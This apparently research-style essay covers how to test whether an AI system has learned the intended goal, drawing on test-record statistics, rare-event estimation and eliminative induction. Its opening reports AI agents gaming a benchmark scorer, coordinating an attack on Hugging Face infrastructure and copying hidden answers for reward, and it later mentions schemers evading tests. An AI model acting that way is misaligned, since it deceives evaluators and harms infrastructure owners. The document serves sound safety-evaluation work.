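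A better argument for METR's reading is that most of the agents already had the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they had got the correct answer by cheating but believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they got it. METR found that many agents were also very confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. An agent in that position would have little use for an answer key but a strong reason to learn how the scorer works. OpenAI's August account nevertheless calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". The five datasets do little to settle the matter, because METR found that agents hoped to learn about the scorer from other agents' runs. An agent with either motive might therefore have opened the same files, and doing so is probably about as likely under one motive as the other.

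The agents departed from what OpenAI intended, even though their motive is uncertain. Their instructions limited them to one specified vulnerability. METR scanned samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended. It saw none that concluded the attack was part of the task. Incompetence and random slips do not plausibly explain hundreds of agents working together. But METR could not repeat the case with the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

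It is less clear that the agents departed from the base objective. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent copied a hidden reference program into its answer and received a positive reward. This general kind of cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. If training rewarded passing by any means, an agent that tries to pass by any means may be aligned with the base objective. The mismatch would then be between the base objective and OpenAI's intentions.

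METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which is some evidence that they didn't care only about their own scores. However, some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

The right repair depends on the cause. Hiding answer keys might stop agents that are looking for solutions, but it would do little about agents that are trying to fool the scorer, and it would not correct a reward that encourages cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR thought this could take weeks or months. Its own investigation, which involved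 six days on OpenAI's premises, covered neither question.

### Why the kind of pseudo-alignment usually stays hidden

Even when a failure clearly comes from a wrong goal, it rarely shows whether the system was proxy-aligned, approximately aligned or suboptimality-aligned. For example, the CoinRun agent would run past the coin under each of three invented accounts. Its goal might be to move right, a proxy for getting the coin. Its goal might be to get the coin, but with an internal representation of "coin" that wrongly includes being next to a wall. Or its goal might be to reach the wall, and it collected coins only because it mistook them for the way there, until a level with the coin elsewhere corrected the mistake. The first account is by far the most plausible, but we judge that from what is known about such small networks, not from the failure.

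The July incident has the same ambiguity. OpenAI found that the more effort agents spent on reasoning, the more likely they were to join the message board where they coordinated the attack. This resembles suboptimality alignment, since longer reasoning brought out the bad behaviour. But 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On those tasks, honest work no longer led to a passing score, and that kind of disconnect is typical of proxy alignment. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to vary reasoning effort and solvability independently.

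### When a rate claim survives

A diverging case counts against a claim about every environment, however rare it is and however hard the testers looked for it, but it may be consistent with a claim about a failure rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer claims a system fails in at most one in 10,000 cases, and testers find one failure in 10,000 randomly chosen cases. If the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63%, so the result is hardly evidence against the claim. A failure within the first ten cases would be evidence against it, because the chance of that is only about 0.1% at the same rate. Both calculations assume random sampling, so they don't apply to a failure that testers found by searching for it.

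Failures must also be independent to count as separate evidence. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they were reading one another's messages, and METR found that over 90% of those already established on the message board quickly joined in. Treating their actions as 700 separate failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence about how often an isolated agent would do the same.

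A failure rate also depends on the conditions in which the model runs. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This is OpenAI's own figure, and METR did not set out to verify the claims in OpenAI's report. If the figure is accurate, the incident is compatible with a low failure rate in ordinary use, but a developer making this argument would need to state the rate before the reduction to show how low.

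## What a clean test record supports

Testers who find no failures at all can still put a limit on how often a system fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, and the testers draw $n$ cases at random. Each case goes well with probability $1-p$, so all of them go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

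$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in such tests is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same limit requires about 50% more tests. Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many tests.

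Suppose a developer runs a million tests without a failure, and its system is used 100 million times a day. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million, which allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test record can't distinguish zero from 300 at that confidence level.

"95% confidence" describes the procedure. If the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. That isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on the prior. (Under Laplace's uniform prior the two numbers happen to agree.)

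### Four assumptions behind the bound

The bound on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. If the million tests are 1,000 scenarios with 1,000 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a scenario pass or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 1,000 tests, and the bound is three in 1,000. Testers can't detect this problem from a clean record, because it contains no failures that could cluster. They can look for clustering in the failures of an earlier version of the system, or in a finer measure such as a quality score. If scores vary much less within a scenario than between scenarios, the effective number of tests is smaller than the number run.

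Test inputs must also come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. One check is to mix test inputs with logged inputs from real use and train a classifier to separate them. If the classifier beats chance, the distributions differ, although the difference may be harmless, such as one in spelling. If the system can tell tests from real use, its record may show only how it behaves under test.

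The bound of $3/n$ holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses a fraction $m$ of them at random, the bound rises to $3/(n(1-m))$. With a grader that misses 90%, the invented developer's bound rises from 300 failures a day to 3,000. Testers can estimate $m$ by planting known failures among the transcripts and counting how many the grader catches, but they can only plant failures that somebody knows how to write. If the grader never catches a certain kind of failure, the record puts no bound on that kind.

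Finally, the system must not change. Littlewood and Strigini worried about repairs because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. A new model version, a new tool or a memory that accumulates over months raises the same worry. Version logs show some of these changes, and rerunning old tests may show others. An assessor should also ask how many versions the developer tried. If 20 versions all fail at exactly the rate the bound is supposed to exclude, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean record by luck.

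### How much change in use the bound survives

Use never matches testing exactly, but part of the bound can survive a mismatch. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in testing, $Q(x)$ its probability in use, and $f(x)$ the probability that the system fails on it. If no case is more than $M$ times likelier in use than in testing, then:

$$r_{\text{use}}=\sum_x Q(x)f(x)\ \le\ M\sum_x P(x)f(x)=M\,r_{\text{test}}$$

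So the failure rate rises at most $M$-fold. With $M=10$, the invented developer's bound goes from 300 failures a day to 3,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows which cases cause the failures. It is pessimistic, because the rate rises tenfold only if all the failures lie in cases that became ten times more common.

The argument fails for cases that had no chance of being included in the tests. If all the tests were in English, they put no limit on how often the system fails in Welsh. Let $u$ be the share of use made up of such cases. The best general bound is then $M\,r_{\text{test}}+u$, since the system might fail on every one of them. If $u$ is just 0.1%, these cases could add 100,000 failures a day, far more than the bound from the million tests allows for the rest.

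The bound does cover a case that the testers could have drawn but happened not to, provided that $M$ is right. But $M$ is a maximum over all cases, including those too rare to appear in the tests or the usage logs, so data alone can't establish it. $M$ can also change overnight. If someone posts a prompt online that reliably breaks the system, that prompt could become a million times more common.

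Untested cases often turn out like the tested cases they resemble, but the bound doesn't support assuming this, and there is some evidence against relying on it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

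### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers ran into the limits of clean records long before anyone deployed a chatbot. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor could conclude from the best possible news, a long test with no failures. For an assessor with no useful prior opinion, they calculated the probability of running for a further time $t$ after $t_0$ hours without failure:

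$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t\mid t_0\text{ clean hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

This is nearly the same as Laplace's formula. After $t_0$ hours of clean testing, it gives an even chance that the system will run for another $t_0$ hours without failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of clean testing, or about 114,000 years. Likewise, the invented developer's million clean tests give an even chance of getting through the next million uses, which take about 14 minutes at 100 million uses a day.

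A strong prior would help, but then the conclusion would come almost entirely from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

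Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove this limit. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

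Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that people use slowly and testers can run quickly. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.1 million years to 16 days. A developer can test a language model on thousands of processors at once, so calendar time is a smaller obstacle for a chatbot than for a flight computer. But a popular chatbot also serves customers on thousands of processors at once. The ratio of tests to uses is what matters, and it is very low for a successful product because any developer will use far more processors for customers than for tests.

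Littlewood and Strigini advised designing the surrounding system so that it does not need ultra-high reliability from the software. British nuclear industry guidelines at the time barred anyone from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever its record, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. The equivalent for an AI system would be to require a person's approval before it does anything irreversible.

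### What if the system never fails?

Littlewood also offers a way around the arithmetic. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits him with the idea that software may be "possibly perfect", and that an assessor can assign a probability to its being perfect. "Perfect" here means only that the program will never fail in a stated environment.

A probability of perfection is attractive because it applies to any amount of use. If a program has a 90% chance of being perfect, it has at least a 90% chance of getting through any number of uses without failing. A low failure rate gives no such guarantee, because the chance of a failure grows with use. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares the two for a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If a critical system on board fails once in ten million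 flights, the chance of no failure over that lifetime is only about 70%. For a car part that has to survive three billion trips, a failure rate of one in a billion leaves a 5% chance of no failure.

Clean tests can raise the probability of perfection, as long as it did not start at zero. Let $\theta$ be the prior probability that the system is perfect, and suppose that if it isn't, it fails at a rate $q$. Bayes' rule gives:

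$$P(\text{perfect}\mid n\text{ clean tests})=\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-q)^n}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $\theta$ is 0.1 and the system passes 10,000 tests. If an imperfect system would fail once in 1,000 cases, its chance of passing them all is about 0.000045, so the probability of perfection rises from 0.1 to 0.9996. If an imperfect system would fail only once in a million cases, its chance of passing them all is 99%, and the probability of perfection rises only to 0.101. As in Haldane's calculation, the result depends on how often the assessor expects an imperfect system to fail.

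Few assessors have a precise opinion about how likely each possible failure rate is. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses only a few probabilities from the assessor and works out the worst case consistent with them. In one example, the assessor gives a probability of 0.5 to perfection, meaning a failure rate of zero, and 0.05 to a failure rate worse than one in 1,000. The other 0.45 belongs to failure rates in between. In the worst case, all of it belongs to rates so close to zero that testing would not reveal them. Even infinitely many clean tests would then raise the probability of perfection only to $0.5/0.95$, or about 0.526.

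Zhao and colleagues thought this was too pessimistic to be useful. They argued that a reasonable assessor would not usually concentrate belief on a single nonzero failure rate. When they spread the same beliefs over a smooth curve with a single peak, 10,000 clean tests brought the probability of perfection to 0.84, and 100,000 brought it to 0.98.

The smooth curve seems fair for ordinary software, but a trained system could have a wrong goal that affects its behavior only in circumstances that tests almost never contain. Such a goal would produce a tiny failure rate, which is a reason to put extra probability on rates close to zero. An assessor who takes that possibility seriously should expect a figure closer to 0.526 than to 0.98, and more tests of the same kind won't help.

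The prior is also hard to defend. Bertolino and Strigini think that most well-known software has a negligible chance of being free of defects. They find it plausible that a very simple program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, has no defects, or that a program is free of one narrow kind of failure that a proof or a rigorous check excludes. A large neural network is not simple, but it could still be free of a narrow kind of failure. For example, if a filter lets a system output only "approve", "reject" or "refer", the system will almost certainly never print a customer's password.

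A developer's track record is only limited evidence that its next model will be good. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product of a development process like a single test in Laplace's formula, so if all ten of a developer's earlier models were good, the next would have an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, of being good too. That is far from certainty, and it assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, while the developer is probably advertising it as different.

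A claim that a system is perfect may be most useful when the system is a backstop. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for a complex system paired with a simple one, where either can prevent an accident on its own. The chance of an accident on a given occasion is at most the complex system's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. This assumes that whether the complex system fails on that occasion is independent of whether the simple one is flawed. If the invented developer adds a backstop with a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound drops from 300 failures a day to an average of 3. That average combines a 99% chance that no failures get through with a 1% chance that the backstop is flawed and as many as 300 do.

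Short tests are still useful. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which its developers delivered with a defect that was certain to lose the mission. One realistic test would have exposed the defect.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The calculations so far treat each test as a pass or a fail, which discards information when the system is a language model. A language model usually picks its words at random according to probabilities it computes, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth try. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the queries. When they sampled 10,000 answers per query, 74.0% of the queries got at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6%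 and 63.9%, so two models with the same result on the single-answer test were not equally safe.

Testers can use these hidden probabilities to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. The statistics of extreme values suggest that at the high end, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries that score above $\psi$ follows a simple pattern:

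$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst query among 90,000, they read off the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and these errors are the dangerous ones because they make a system look safer than it is.

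The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, the average error was a factor of about 1.5 (0.19 orders of magnitude). Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. For the invented developer, one day's use is two orders of magnitude more than the million tests, but a year's use is over four and a half orders of magnitude more. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts have the same weakness as the 3/n bound.

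Another approach, importance sampling, makes a rare behaviour more common and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely and sample from the altered model. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method matched estimates from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

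In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the model to produce them. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could check independently. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That is impressive for 128 samples per estimate, not counting the training. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, the largest model they used had about 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate applies to a single fixed prompt.

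Any importance-sampling estimate of a failure's probability will usually be too low if the altered model rarely produces one of the ways the failure can happen, and nothing in the samples will reveal the error. A result of zero is especially suspect. When Yang and colleagues tried a competing method, by Dorman and colleagues, on events they knew had probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found no instances.

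Newer work tries to reduce the dependence on an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but devote more of the budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the failure. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses how to score such estimates, since an underestimate can hide a real failure and an overestimate can waste auditors' time.

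All these methods require the tester to define the bad behaviour before measuring it, so they give no estimate for a failure that nobody has thought to define. For a defined failure, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, the tester can learn much more from a clean record with these methods than with the 3/n bound.

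## Listing rival goals and testing them against each other

Different goals can produce the same clean record, so an assessor has to look for tests that distinguish between them. This method, called eliminative induction, is much older than computers.

### From Bacon's lists to Bayes' rule

Francis Bacon described an early version of this method in 1620. To find out what heat is, he listed things that give heat, such as the sun's rays, alongside similar things that don't, such as moonlight. Then he rejected every candidate that the lists contradicted. Moonlight is bright but doesn't warm anything, so heat can't be brightness. The remaining candidate was a kind of motion.

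In 1843, John Stuart Mill turned the idea into rules for finding causes. His method of difference compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If an effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause, or part of it. Langosco and colleagues in effect applied this method when they moved the coin away from the end of the level.

The standard medical example comes from a Vienna hospital in the 1840s, where far more women died of childbed fever in one maternity ward than in another. Ignaz Semmelweis rejected overcrowding as the cause because the safer ward was more crowded, and he rejected the women's position during birth because changing it made no difference. He eventually concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses into the deadlier ward on their hands. Bird, in *Eliminative Abduction*, calls this kind of reasoning "Holmesian inference" and argues that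 in the best cases evidence can eliminate every hypothesis but one.

Norton argues in *Science and Certainty* that ruling out alternatives can support scientists' near certainty about the basic principles of a mature science. His example is quantum discontinuity, the conclusion of early twentieth-century physicists that some quantities change in jumps. Those physicists had a fairly clear idea of the alternatives, but nobody has a comparable list of the goals that a neural network might learn.

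Strict elimination also requires the evidence to contradict a hypothesis, and evidence about goals rarely does. An agent that seeks red things may still end up at a blue door, perhaps because it didn't notice anything red. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, starts from the ordinary idea that a hypothesis must be false if it gets the observable world wrong, and may have some claim to being true if it gets it right. The Bayesian form of elimination makes this a matter of degree. A rival loses probability whenever the evidence is less likely on that rival than it is on average across all the hypotheses:

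$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

Suppose three hypotheses about a system's goal have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% (invented figures), and a test refutes the first while the other two predict the result equally well. Those two then rise to 60% and 40%. The ratio between them is unchanged, so refuting one rival does not favour the base objective over the remaining rivals.

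An assessor can also reject many hypotheses at once. John Earman, who defended eliminative induction in the 1990s, pointed to physicists who had mapped out families of possible theories of gravity, so that one experiment could exclude many theories.

### Where to look for candidates

An assessor finds most candidate rival goals by searching the training data for anything that was present when the system earned its reward and absent when it didn't. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells a fable about a network that had supposedly learned to detect enemy tanks in photos of a forest. The photos with tanks were all taken on sunny days and the rest on cloudy days, so the network had learned to detect sunshine.

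An assessor can find more candidate goals by writing out the chain of events that connects the system's action to its reward. Arbital's *Environmental goals* considers an AI system whose developers reward it for putting an apricot on a plate. A person looks at the plate and presses a button, which sends the system a signal. In training, the system gets the signal exactly when it puts an apricot on the plate. Its goal could therefore be the apricot, the person's belief that there is one, the button press, or the signal itself. Arbital's list of ways this could go wrong also serves as a list of tests. The system might be able to make a fake apricot that fools the person, or gain control of the button or of the channel that carries the signal.

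Training may even favour a goal further down the chain. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a similar system that learns about strawberries from a person's button presses. If a few strawberry-shaped fakes are among the training cases, the best way to predict the button presses is to model what makes a person *believe* something is a strawberry.

An assessor can't test every correlated feature, but *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* gives a reason to test some first. A system that pursues a good proxy has less to compute. Humans, for example, avoid pain directly, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The most likely proxies are therefore features that are easy to detect and have a stable causal link to the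 base objective. The 2019 paper adds that complex environments offer more proxies and make them more useful, so the list of rival goals should be longer for a system trained on complicated tasks.

To check for approximate alignment, the assessor should list slightly distorted versions of the base objective as candidate goals and test them with unusual instances of the concepts involved, such as rare kinds of dirt for a cleaning robot. In suboptimality alignment, limits on the system's reasoning hide the difference between its goal and the base objective, so the assessor should keep the situation the same and give the system more time to think or better information.

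For language models, assessors can also draw on attempts to classify the motives that training might produce. The behavioural selection model, from late 2025, is a way of working out which patterns of thinking would lead to behaviour in training that gets those patterns selected. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes some prominent candidates. "Fitness-seekers" pursue influence in deployment, or something closely tied to it such as reward, for its own sake. "Schemers" pursue that influence as a means to another long-term goal. "Kludges" pursue a mix of proxies that were rewarded in training, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases and flattering the user.

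All of these would behave the same way in training, and all would cheat whenever cheating was rewarded, so cheating doesn't show which one a model is. An assessor could offer the model a way to get reward that is unlike anything in training. By the post's reasoning, a capable reward-seeker has a motive to take the offer, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. A schemer that suspected a test might turn the offer down, so a refusal wouldn't distinguish it from an aligned system.

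The post acknowledges that the model leaves out a system's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment, which could make an assessor's list out of date.

Candidate goals could also come from the system itself. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* proposes "inverse constitution learning", which would use a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal activity to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows.

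### The maze with numbers

After listing the candidate goals, the assessor predicts how a system with each goal would behave in various possible tests, and first runs the tests where the predictions differ most.

In a variation on the red-door example, with invented numbers, the door was also always the nearest object. The assessor gives a probability of 0.3 to the agent's goal being to reach doors, 0.4 to reaching red things, 0.2 to reaching the nearest object, and 0.1 to unlisted rivals, which are goals the assessor hasn't thought of. Another maze like the old ones couldn't distinguish the listed goals, because they all lead to the same door. So the assessor builds a maze with a blue door at the far end and a red ball much closer to the start. The agent passes the ball and goes to the door.

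| Goal | Probability before | Probability of this result, given the goal | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.81 |
| Reach something red | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| Reach the nearest object | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Unlisted rivals | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.353, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. Before the test, the assessor thought the agent was more likely to be seeking red things than doors. After it, doors are much more likely than red things. The probability of the unlisted rival goals also rose, because the result was more likely under those goals (0.5) than on average (0.353).

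"Something red" is still twice as probable as "the nearest object", as it was before the test, because an agent with either goal would have stopped at the ball. If the agent had stopped there, the assessor would have needed another test to find out which of the two goals it had. A maze with a grey box nearest the start, a red ball further on and a blue door at the end would have distinguished all three goals in a single run.

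These mazes set the rival goal against the base objective, so they can detect a rival only if it is strong enough to override that objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a test that can detect weaker rivals. A language-model agent had to cross a grid to a goal square and could choose between two equally good paths, one of which had a key on it that opened nothing. An agent whose only goal is to reach the square has no reason to prefer the path with the key.

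The agent succeeded every time on grids where it needed a key to unlock a door, but across the tests, useless goal-like objects systematically influenced its behavior. A test like this can detect preferences that a direct conflict between goals would miss. It can't show that the agent would ever give up the real goal for a key, and a weak preference may never cause harm.

### Does passing a severe test add anything?

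Karl Popper denied that evidence makes theories probable. He gave a theory credit for surviving serious attempts to refute it, but held that this credit only describes the theory's past performance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo later made the idea of a serious attempt more precise. On her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits the hypothesis and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. If passing such a test were a separate kind of support, an assessor might confirm robust alignment without eliminating its rivals.

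The invented numbers from the maze show why that is difficult. If the agent isn't seeking doors, its probability of passing the test is an average over the other goals, weighted by how probable they were:

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not seeking doors})=\frac{0.012+0.006+0.050}{0.7}\approx 0.097$$

By this estimate, an agent that wasn't seeking doors would have failed about 90% of the time, which would make the test fairly severe. The estimate is uncertain because nearly three quarters of the 0.097 chance of passing comes from the unlisted rivals, and the figure of 0.5 for them is little more than a guess. Judging how severely the maze tests "the agent seeks doors" requires estimating how the agent would behave under goals nobody has thought of.

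Mayo answers that a severe test checks for a particular error, and that passing it supports only the claim that this error is absent. The maze is then a severe test of the claim that the agent doesn't just seek red things, because an agent that did would have failed 97% of the time, but it is not a severe test of the claim that the agent is robustly aligned. This seems the right way to describe the result, but it makes passing a severe test a careful way of ruling out an alternative rather than an additional kind of support.

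Severity is still useful because it directs attention to how a result came about. Suppose the agent fails the blue-door maze, and the developer trains it on blue doors until it passes. This pass is weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, because an agent that had learned to seek anything red or blue might also pass, at least if the training mazes contained nothing else in those colours. A careful Bayesian who knew this history would reach the same conclusion by raising the probability of a pass under the rival hypotheses. Developers don't always report the history, so an assessor has to ask for it.

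Even the strongest candidate for going beyond elimination, a test that would probably expose any error in a whole class, still works by elimination. For example, a long record without failures on randomly drawn tests is strong evidence against every goal that would cause frequent failures, including goals that nobody has listed. This is an advantage over testing goals by name, but it eliminates high failure rates rather than particular goals, and only on the distribution that the testers sampled.

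### Two goals that one environment cannot separate

More runs in the same room won't distinguish the 2019 paper's button-seeker from its lamp-seeker, because the button there always lights the lamp. The assessor has to break that link, for instance by disconnecting the button and installing another switch that lights the lamp.

| Situation | System that seeks button presses | System that seeks lamplight |
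|---|---|---|
| The button works and there is no switch | Presses the button | Presses the button |
| The button is dead, the switch works, and the system knows this | Presses the button | Uses the switch |
| The button is dead, the switch works, and the system doesn't know | Presses the button | Presses the button, at least at first |

The last row is easy to overlook. Right after the change, a system whose goal is to light the lamp will keep pressing the button until it learns about the switch. If the assessor counts button presses during that time, the system will look like one whose goal is to press the button. The assessor should first let the system see that the switch now lights the lamp and the button no longer does.

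Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much an experimenter can learn about that function by changing the environment. Some differences between reward functions, such as a doubling of every reward, never show up in behaviour and don't matter to an assessor. Others, like the difference between the button and the lamp, are hidden in one environment but visible in another.

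An experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can infer an agent's rewards from surprisingly few experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay put or move to the other state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the agent's favourite state, and the same procedure finds its least favourite. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either its favourite or its least favourite state. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter narrows down the point at which the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's value on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can offer this choice for every state at once in a single environment. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the whole procedure takes about 27 experiments.

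Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also studied a setting with a limited choice of environments. Their rule makes the advice to run the separating cases first precise: pick the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions, even if the agent's behavior is as uninformative as possible. Following it takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested the rule on a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single layout still misjudged the value of some square by more than 5, while choosing new layouts by the rule worked well.

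Later work reduced the number of environments further. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) concludes that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, if they differ in the right way and the agent chooses its actions with a particular kind of randomness. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) proves, under different assumptions, that two test environments can establish alignment across a family of environments.

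This is encouraging, but the theory assumes an agent acts optimally, or nearly so, on one fixed reward function over states that the experimenter has already listed. A trained system may not fit that description. If its goal depends on something missing from the list, such as whether anyone is watching, the inferred rewards may be badly wrong outside the experiments.

The theory also shows why elimination should be a matter of degree. An agent that is indifferent between all states might do anything, so no experiment can strictly refute the hypothesis that a system has no preferences. Amin and Singh exclude this hypothesis by definition, but a Bayesian can reject it on the evidence, at least if the indifferent agent picks its moves at random. With four possible directions, such an agent would produce any particular sequence of 20 moves about once in a trillion attempts.

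### Automating the search for separating cases

Images and text don't come with a short list of states, so an automated search has to find the rivals as well as the tests. Arbital warns that a standard way of asking people about difficult cases may ask about the wrong ones. In the tank fable, a program might generate meaningless patterns of intermediate brightness and ask whether they show tanks. The user would say no each time, and the program would learn a more exact boundary between sunny and dull pictures without ever finding what else the photos had in common. Arbital suggests, among other things, blocking the concept that the program has already learned and seeing whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same data.

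Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, did something similar for programs that classify images and text. One of their motivating examples is chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in their chest, so a classifier can score well by spotting the drain and then fail on patients who haven't had treatment. To expose such rivals, Lee and colleagues trained one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. In simplified form, training minimises this quantity:

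$$\sum_i L_{\text{train}}(f_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i;f_j)$$

The first term measures how badly each head $f_i$ fits the labelled training data. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled data, or how much knowing one head's answers helps predict another's. Penalising mutual information pushes the heads towards different features. Rewarding disagreement wouldn't do this, because a head could always give the opposite answer to another head while relying on the same feature.

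Suppose the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head may learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The program then finds the new pictures on which the heads' predictions differ most, such as a cow in a desert, and a person labels them. With two heads, a single label was sometimes enough to pick the better one. When two features coincided perfectly in the training data, the method did better with four labels than two retraining methods did with 128.

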